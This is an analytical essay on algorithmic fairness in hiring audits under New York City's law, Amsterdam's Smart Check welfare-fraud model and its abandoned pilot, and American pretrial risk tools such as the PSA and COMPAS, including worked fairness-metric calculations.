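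Job seekers would still have to find the results useful. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure routinely fails, in fields from mortgages to medicine. In their view, at least one of the steps between disclosure and a better decision usually fails. They also argue that disclosures compete with one another, so even a good one reaches people who have stopped reading. The research that Wright and colleagues review is only slightly more favorable. It suggests that disclosure and consent rules help some people in some circumstances and can backfire. For example, equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements can reduce applications from minority candidates.

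The standard reply is to point to restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that a large salmonella outbreak had raised illness across Southern California just before the grades were introduced, and that admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. So the best-known success of disclosure shows that it can change how businesses behave, but is much weaker evidence that it made people healthier.

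Even that limited success depended on conditions that New York's hiring law lacks. Public inspectors visit every restaurant, while employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them, and then hire the auditor. Diners see one letter at the door when they are choosing where to eat, and can walk to the next restaurant. A job seeker would have to find a PDF of selection rates on a careers website, and may have no other employer to apply to. The students who looked for these audit reports clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer. Most importantly, a restaurant loses money when a diner leaves, but a shop with 700 applicants for a few jobs is barely affected if ten withdraw.

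A public archive would therefore probably help regulators, journalists and lawyers more than it would help applicants. It could still be very useful, because those readers can compare employers and take them to court.

### A fair score that measures nothing

A hiring tool that advanced a random half of all applicants would do well in a bias audit. It would advance about half of every group, so with enough applicants every impact ratio would be close to 1.00. The rules allow invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores.

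The coin lacks validity, meaning that its result does not predict who will be good at the job. To audit validity, the shop could score all its applicants, hire some without looking at the scores, and see a year later whether the high scorers had made fewer mistakes at the till. If it hired only high scorers, it would not learn how the others would have done. Passing one kind of audit does not imply passing the other. A typing test might predict very well who will be a good transcriber and still have an impact ratio of 0.7 for some group.

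Under federal law, employers must show that a test with unequal effects is related to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the lasting question of civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. New York City modelled its impact ratio on the EEOC's guidelines but left this question out. The rules include a worked example in which an employer scores people for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example shows how to calculate the ratio, but not what culture fit is or whether it helps anyone do the work.

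The Trump administration is also attacking federal protection, as Burrows notes, though New York State has since written liability for unequal effects into its own law, according to Paul, Weiss's *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026*. But under these laws, a tool's validity becomes an issue only once someone has shown a disparity, so they give nobody a reason to question a tool that is equally useless for everyone.

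There is some reason to think such tools are on sale. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that, as far as he knows, no vendor of these products has allowed an independent audit of validity, although many advertise their bias audits. Some tools assess personality from games, for instance by how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. Others analyse one-way video interviews, in which candidates answer set questions with no interviewer present. Narayanan describes a 2021 test of one of these, Retorio, by the journalists Harlan and Schnuck. When they digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, the score rose sharply. Adding glasses to the candidate's face had the same effect.

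If bookshelves are equally common among men and women and among all races, a tool that favors candidates with bookshelves will have good impact ratios. The bookshelf test shows that this product responded to something with no bearing on the job, though it does not prove that every such product is worthless. Engineers could probably train a model to ignore the background. The tool would then pass both the bias audit and the bookshelf test, but there would still be no evidence that whatever else it picks up from a video predicts good work.

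Requiring validity audits would be the most useful single change to New York City's law. Vendors would have to produce evidence or withdraw their claims, and some tools would presumably disappear. Small employers would find this requirement harder to meet because they may hire too few people to learn anything from their own records, but they could rely on studies of similar jobs elsewhere.

Narayanan also raises an objection that validity audits would not settle. He thinks the main harm is that these tools demean people by making their chances in life depend on performing for a machine and guessing what it scores highly. Employers use the tools mostly to fill jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. A bias audit would not reveal this uneven use, because it compares only people whom the tool has assessed.

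This is a moral argument, and its force seems to depend partly on whether the test makes sense. Few people would feel demeaned by having to work a practice till to get a job as a cashier. If a large study found that the balloon game predicts mistakes at the till, some people would accept the game as a fair test, but others would still find it degrading to have to pop balloons for a job.

Employers can fairly reply that ordinary hiring is not much better. Narayanan agrees that traditional interviews predict performance poorly in many jobs. He suspects that employers therefore care little whether the software works, and use it because it saves money and lets them avoid admitting that they do not know how to choose. He calls the bias audit a bandage for a bandage, because it treats a fault in a tool that covers up a broken process. Human recruiters have biases too, and no law makes employers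 publish them. But this reply justifies cheap screening more than it justifies the games and videos. If nothing beyond basic qualifications predicts who will do well, an employer could check those and pick at random among qualified applicants, which would cost less than the software and spare applicants the games.

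## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

New York's law let employers decide much of what they tested and published, whereas Amsterdam's welfare department chose to test and publish a great deal. Between 2019 and 2023 it developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on live applications and gave journalists access to it. It is unusual to know this much about an AI system deployed by a public body, because independent evaluations of such systems are comparatively rare (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026).

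Amsterdam was trying not to repeat a national disaster. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how a court in The Hague had meanwhile ruled on privacy grounds against SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

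### What the city built

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

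Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its staff did. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's past benefits, total assets and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic, and sometimes for pairs of them, and adds these up to produce a score. An official could see, for instance, that a fourth address had raised someone's score and a history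 of benefits had lowered it.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry on Smart Check, one employee then checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. The newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, according to its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists'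 tests on its own data and sent them the totals.

This openness let outsiders confirm the city's findings of bias and discover a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. But the journalists published their results in June 2025, long after the project had ended. The register entry was less useful. Its September 2025 version marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and judges applications better. Those claims date from before the live pilot.

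### The repair and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The model's inputs did not include sex or nationality, so it must have relied on characteristics correlated with them.

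The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had judged 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. An engineer can count each of those 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.83. The remaining 60 Western cases count as 0.83 each, and the remaining 40 non-Western cases as 1.25. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 cases judged worth investigating and 50 judged not, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western nationality as signs of a bad application. Amsterdam adjusted its weights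 in the same directions.

Reweighting makes the same correction whether investigators had been too harsh on non-Western applicants or those applicants really had made more mistakes, so it doesn't identify which of the old judgments were wrong.

On paper, the correction did what the city wanted. The model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue. But the correction covered only nationality. Men fared no better than before, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

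Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could still hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Pooled data can hide disparities in New York's audits in a similar way. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, explain that engineers cannot check every combination of traits because each added trait multiplies the number of groups, and soon there are too few people in each to measure fairness.

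In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

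The extra investigations probably came from a badly set threshold. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, because the data came only from people the city already suspected, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this problem, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

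Part of the reversal could have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 107 women and 88 men, a difference of 22%. With numbers this small, a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. This may be why the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing because the city could not yet say "definitely" that the model was not discriminating.

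The same account reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method and that false positives fell. This contradicts the journalists' reporting, which is more credible because they used the pilot's counts of right and wrong flags and published their data.

The project appears to have ended in November 2023, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024 and the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) gives 2025. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed on April 17, 2024. Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods gives the same month. Its other article says the project ended nearly a year after its reporting began, which fits because the newsroom filed its request in January 2023.

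By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. Openness probably helped before any journalist had published anything, because the city had measured the bias and could not easily have hidden it.

### Four measures of one model

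Whether the first model was unfair, and to whom, depends on how one counts its mistakes. According to results published by Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
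| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 13.70 ÷ 34.58 = 39.6% | 17.68 ÷ 53.04 = 33.3% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 13.70 ÷ 52.98 = 25.9% | 17.68 ÷ 40.29 = 43.9% |

The last row also depends on how many people in each group had nothing to investigate. The false positive rates that Lighthouse Reports published imply that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, meaning the shares of applications that did merit investigation, were therefore about 47% and 60%.

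Three of the four measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Better engineering could not have made all four measures equal for both groups, as a short derivation shows.

Call the base rate p. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of applications meriting investigation that the model misses, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate). Out of all applicants, the model rightly flags p × (1 − FNR). For every person it flags rightly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of all applicants, and dividing by 1 − p, the share with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate:

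FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out this identity for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but it holds for any model that sorts people into two classes. In Amsterdam, the first factor, p/(1 − p), was 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch ones. If engineers had given both groups the PPV and FNR that the model had for Dutch applicants, 60.4% and 55.6%, the other two factors would have been the same for everyone. The false positive rate would then have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 43% for non-Dutch ones.

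The exceptions are special cases. If both groups have the same base rate, the first factor is equal too. If the model never flags anyone wrongly, the false positive rate is zero for both groups, even if their base rates differ. Even a perfect model would flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other.

The identity rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a more accurate model could narrow all the gaps at once. A perfect model would reduce the gap in shares flagged from 18 percentage points to 13 and remove the gaps in errors. Lighthouse Reports therefore claims more than the identity proves when it says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. That trade-off is strict when engineers adjust a model without making it more accurate. Reweighting was roughly that kind of adjustment, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

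Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This aim is defensible, but achieving it would still have left blameless non-Dutch applicants about a third more likely to be investigated than blameless Dutch ones. If the share had been 13.70% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

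All of these calculations also depend on the investigators' judgments being correct. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had wrongly applied it to about a fifth of the non-Dutch applicants who received it, the true base rates would have been equal, and errors in the labels would have caused the apparent conflict between the measures. Buyl and De Bie describe this as a general limit on testing for fairness, since the tests require a true answer for comparison, and often the only answer available comes from the people whose bias is in question.

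People must therefore still choose between measures. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that fairness metrics partly overlap with the legal test for discrimination but can never replace it. A metric can show that a model selects more people from one group, but a court also has to ask whether the difference serves a legitimate aim, whether the method is suited and proportionate to that aim, and whether a less intrusive method would do.

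### The Participation Council's objection

Amsterdam sought the views of people it would use the model on. In autumn 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

The Council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Its broadest objection was that running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent.

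The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and found nothing in more than half of those cases, they found problems with fewer than 3.5% of people. Some of those problems would have been honest errors, though caseworkers must also have missed some fraud.

The city dropped age and reduced the number of characteristics, which answered the first complaint, but it did much less about the other two. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have accepted Smart Check, because there was too much emotion in the group and a fear of another scandal.

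The officials still had a good case. They found the model's bias before its use became routine, and the city stopped it, as a pilot is supposed to allow. Their tests also showed that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, but the city gave the work back to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described this as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

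A successful pilot would have strengthened the officials' case further. For example, caseworkers might flag 700 of 10,000 applications and find problems in 300. If a model flagged only 500, including the same 300, and spread its mistakes evenly across every group, needless investigations would fall from 400 to 200. That would matter a great deal to the 200 people spared, and it would partly answer the Council, because an intrusion is easier to justify when it achieves more.

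It would not have answered the whole objection, because the city would still have been scoring 10,000 people for suspicion to find 300. Officials could reply that caseworkers already read all 10,000 applications, so a score adds little intrusion. But that defence works only if the existing level of suspicion is acceptable, and the Council did not accept it. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, claimants' duty to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of them. A more accurate model would not address those complaints because, as with the bank's divorce forecasts, the dispute was about the purpose itself.

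In November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending Smart Check because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that it was useful and necessary enough to justify that risk. A successful pilot would have shown that the model was useful, but to show that it was necessary, the city would also have had to consider alternatives. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts suggested that a government might do better to prevent fraud in the first place, given what such a system costs to build and run properly. Weerts still thinks an algorithm for detecting fraud could be acceptable in some cases, whereas Amnesty International wants public bodies to stop using AI for such decisions altogether.

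De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The statistics and many of the difficulties with fairness would be much the same. But a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter instead of an unnecessary investigation, so the model could make many more mistakes before it did serious harm.

### What benefit recipients think

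The Participation Council had only 15 members, so other recipients may not have shared its distrust. There seems to have been no large survey of Amsterdam's claimants about Smart Check, but research elsewhere suggests that claimants are more wary of such systems than other people are. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, respondents chose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide claims faster but wrongly reject more people.

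A representative sample of 987 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than other people's. The difference was 5.7 points among 1,462 people in Britain, half of whom claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

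These differences are modest, but non-claimants did not know about them. Asked to guess how claimants would answer, they overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, did not noticeably improve non-claimants' guesses. Officials who rely on general opinion polls, or on their own sense of what claimants would tolerate, are therefore likely to overestimate how welcome an AI system is to claimants.

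In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared similarly about accuracy, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Governments that advertise AI as a way to process claims faster may be offering something that recipients value less than other people do.

The British study also tested a common safeguard, the option to appeal to a human. Telling people that claimants had this option had no significant effect on their preferences, although they believed that it existed. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union for recipients, worried that with Smart Check, officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" and mistakes would become harder to correct. For someone living on benefits, a successful appeal may come too late. *Turning noise into signal* (Kuseyri, 2026) lists deeper debt and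 the loss of a home among the consequences of discriminatory welfare algorithms in Europe.

The surveys do not show that claimants would reject a model that worked as Smart Check was meant to. They covered deciding claims rather than choosing whom to investigate, and the AI in them was never more accurate than the public servants. When it was just as fast and accurate, British respondents still slightly preferred the human, with an average of 45.4 out of 100. Many claimants might still welcome a model that halved the number of needless home visits.

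Dong and colleagues argue that governments should consult claimants directly instead of relying on majority opinion. Amsterdam's Participation Council was one way to do that. On January 24, 2024, two months after the alderman stopped Smart Check, the city council abolished the Participation Council. In its official notice, the city attributed the decision to an evaluation that found the Participation Council's system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). While it prepared a replacement, the city planned to consult organizations that represent claimants, with no ordinance governing those consultations.

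## Predicting crime to decide who is jailed before trial

Amsterdam used its model to choose people for investigation, and American courts use similar forecasts to help decide who is jailed before trial. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, which may be months away. The judge can release the defendant outright, order supervision or drug tests, set cash bail, or refuse release. Defendants who cannot pay the bail stay in jail. On any given day, almost 500,000 people who are legally presumed innocent are in American jails awaiting trial.

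Judges often have to decide quickly, and with little information, whether to jail a defendant before trial. Pretrial risk tools estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Reformers have promoted the tools as a fairer basis for release than the ability to pay bail. When New Jersey ended nearly all use of cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider a risk score but left the decision to them.

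### What the tools predict

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction applies its own rules to turn these into a recommendation. The judge sees the scores, the nine facts and the recommendation, and can ignore all of them.

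COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), is much less open. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. Some of its data come from a questionnaire that asks defendants, for example, whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal.

Neither tool seems to involve advanced AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that most risk tools rely on older statistical methods that add up weighted factors. It also cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. In that review, a randomly chosen defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did neither 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

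In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk COMPAS score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because measures of fairness conflict here as they did in Amsterdam.

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people on the basis of a COMPAS score if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Critics call this "precrime", because the state locks someone up for what they might do. They argue that it fails to treat people as responsible agents, who can still choose to obey the law, and that it shifts the aim of justice from rehabilitating people to confining them. Narayanan does not take a side here, but he complains that the comparison between races became so prominent that people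 neglected the question of what the state owes to any defendant.

### Seven flaws

*Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by Wang, Narayanan and colleagues, criticizes such tools more broadly. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits the applicants a model predicts will get the highest grades, but not one that admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. It also excludes software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, because that software does not make decisions about individuals.

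Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples, and examined eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and were well enough documented to criticize. Besides COMPAS and ImpactPro, the health-care algorithm that predicted costs, these were tools for predicting child maltreatment, job performance, student dropout, loan repayment, suicide and life insurance risk. They found at least partial evidence of each of seven flaws in all eight tools. The evidence is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw, partly because some developers disclose so little, but it is much stronger for COMPAS.

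They maintain that technical fixes cannot remove any of the seven flaws. That seems too strong for three of them.

A tool's training data may not match the people it scores. The Public Safety Assessment's developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The risk thresholds there are therefore far off, and too many people are jailed. A jurisdiction with enough records of its own could recalibrate the scores.

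Defendants may also adapt their behavior to the tool, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Most people can guess the best answer to a question about stealing food, and Northpointe acknowledges that some defendants may fake their answers. The PSA avoids this problem by using only age and criminal records.

It is harder to give defendants a real chance to contest a score. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS results that defendants could not challenge. An open formula like the PSA's makes such errors easier to spot, but someone still needs a chance to point them out. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges used written files to make the first release decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could correct a mistake beforehand. A hearing would help with this, but publishing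 more about the formula would not. Wang and colleagues note that proper appeals would take up much of the time that developers promise to save.

Engineering can do less about the mismatch between the crimes a court wants to predict and the arrests a tool predicts. The data record only arrests. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, so the records make Black people in particular look more likely to offend than they are. Courts have no better measure of crime to switch to, whereas hospitals had diagnoses. Courts are better placed to predict missed court dates, because they record those themselves.

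There are also limits to how well anyone can predict an individual's life. No record made beforehand could reveal a crime committed on the spur of the moment. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these people did unrealistically well because they were told after each guess whether it was right, feedback that judges never get. Dressel and Farid's other result is harder to dismiss. They found that a simple model with only two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137, so the extra information evidently added very little.

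The sixth flaw is that measures of fairness conflict with each other. Better engineering can reduce this conflict but not eliminate it. The last flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and this may be the most serious flaw for pretrial detention.

### Whether bail would help

Suppose 100 defendants in each of two counties have a risk score of 30%, and the score is accurate, so 30 in each county would be rearrested if the judge released them without bail. In the first county, cash bail would prevent 25 of those rearrests. In the second, it would prevent only five and cause ten new ones, because ten people would lose their jobs while in jail and later commit crimes. Setting bail for everyone would therefore result in five rearrests in the first county and 35 in the second, even though the risk scores are the same.

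Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by how the judge's decision would affect whether they are rearrested. Some would be rearrested whatever the judge decided, and some would not be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent a rearrest in the third group and cause one in the fourth. A conventional risk score cannot separate people whose rearrest bail would prevent from people on whom it would have no effect, because the score predicts only what happens without bail.

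Bail probably does make some defendants' outcomes worse. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can increase reoffending. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) reports that even a day in jail can worsen later crime and court attendance. It is a survey of studies for the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass incarceration.

Better research could reduce this flaw. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would take account of what would happen under each decision a judge could make. They have not built such scores for any court, and doing so would be difficult because researchers can observe what a defendant does only under the decision the judge actually made. Predicting who will miss court also does not reveal other ways to get people there. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number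 who failed to appear.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is illegitimate unless its developer shows otherwise. It argues that the public accepted these systems because of promises about accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a legitimate system must at least keep those promises. The flaws arise in modelling steps that all such systems share, so a new system will probably have them too. The paper lists 27 questions for developers to answer. It would demand less of a travel agency that predicts who will book a holiday than of a state that can jail someone who has no alternative.

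This argument only partly fits pretrial tools, because many use only simple statistics and a judge makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply less strongly to such borderline cases. They also deliberately leave out objections to the institutions that use the tools, so a tool could pass all 27 questions even if jailing people on a forecast is unjust.

### The case for the formula

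The usual alternative to a flawed risk score is also a forecast, based on a judge's impression of how dangerous someone seems. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) provide the strongest evidence that a formula could do better. They trained a machine learning model on data about 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges in bail hearings to consider only whether defendants would return to court. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

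The judges might still have had good reasons that were missing from the data, or they might have been willing to accept high risks. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by chance. If judges rank risk well, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. But the additional people stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of risk. For example, the second most lenient fifth of judges could have taken all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

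The researchers then simulated jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk. Crime would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed would fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Courts could achieve either result while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" in the New York figures mainly means failing to appear in court, but the researchers found similar gains in national data that included rearrests. They had to use the behavior of similar people whom judges did release to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The gains remained substantial even when they assumed that the jailed defendants were considerably riskier than their records suggested.

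A second model, trained to predict the judges' own decisions, also did better than the judges. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice because of something about a particular case, such as the defendant's appearance, they usually made a worse decision. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and others in which some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the useful details in the case file and ignored the rest.

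These results fit a long record, which Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners seeking parole in Illinois one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. On each kind of case, his points predicted about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists, and unlike the psychiatrists, he made a prediction for everyone. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered similar studies from several fields and argued that statistical rules are seldom worse than expert judgment and often better. A later review of 136 comparisons found that rules were clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

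Recht argues that this result is almost inevitable given how researchers set up the contest. Suppose they give a forecast *p* a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the person is rearrested and 0 if not. If a share *q* of the people with identical records are rearrested, then giving all of them the same forecast produces an average penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when the forecast *p* equals *q*, the group's average. If *q* is 30%, the lowest penalty is 0.21. A judge who gives half the group a 10% risk and the other half 50%, based on impressions unrelated to who reoffends, gets 0.25. The formula gets a lower penalty because it ignores such irrelevant details.

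The same equation shows why better software can improve the forecast only up to a limit. Even the ideal forecast leaves the term *q*(1 − *q*), which only more information about the people in the group could reduce. A much more capable AI system with the same nine facts as the PSA could not get below this limit.

Rules predict better than people only when there are few possible outcomes, the important information is machine-readable, the future resembles the past, and success means being right on average. Meehl's own example of what a rule can miss is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg, which a human would notice. Meehl argued that we should still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. Recht accepts this as a way to compare forecasts, but not as a complete account of good decisions. A judge may consider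 benefits to a defendant that the score leaves out, and defendants care more about what happens to them than about the average.

### What judges did with the scores

The gains in the New York simulation depend on judges following the algorithm, and real judges often do not. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. Their data covered 9,855 first arrests. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the PSA, partly funded the research.

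The PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who did not see the recommendation released only 20% of those defendants, and judges who saw it released 28%. The increase matters for the liberty of the people released, but judges who saw the recommendation still set cash bail for most of these defendants.

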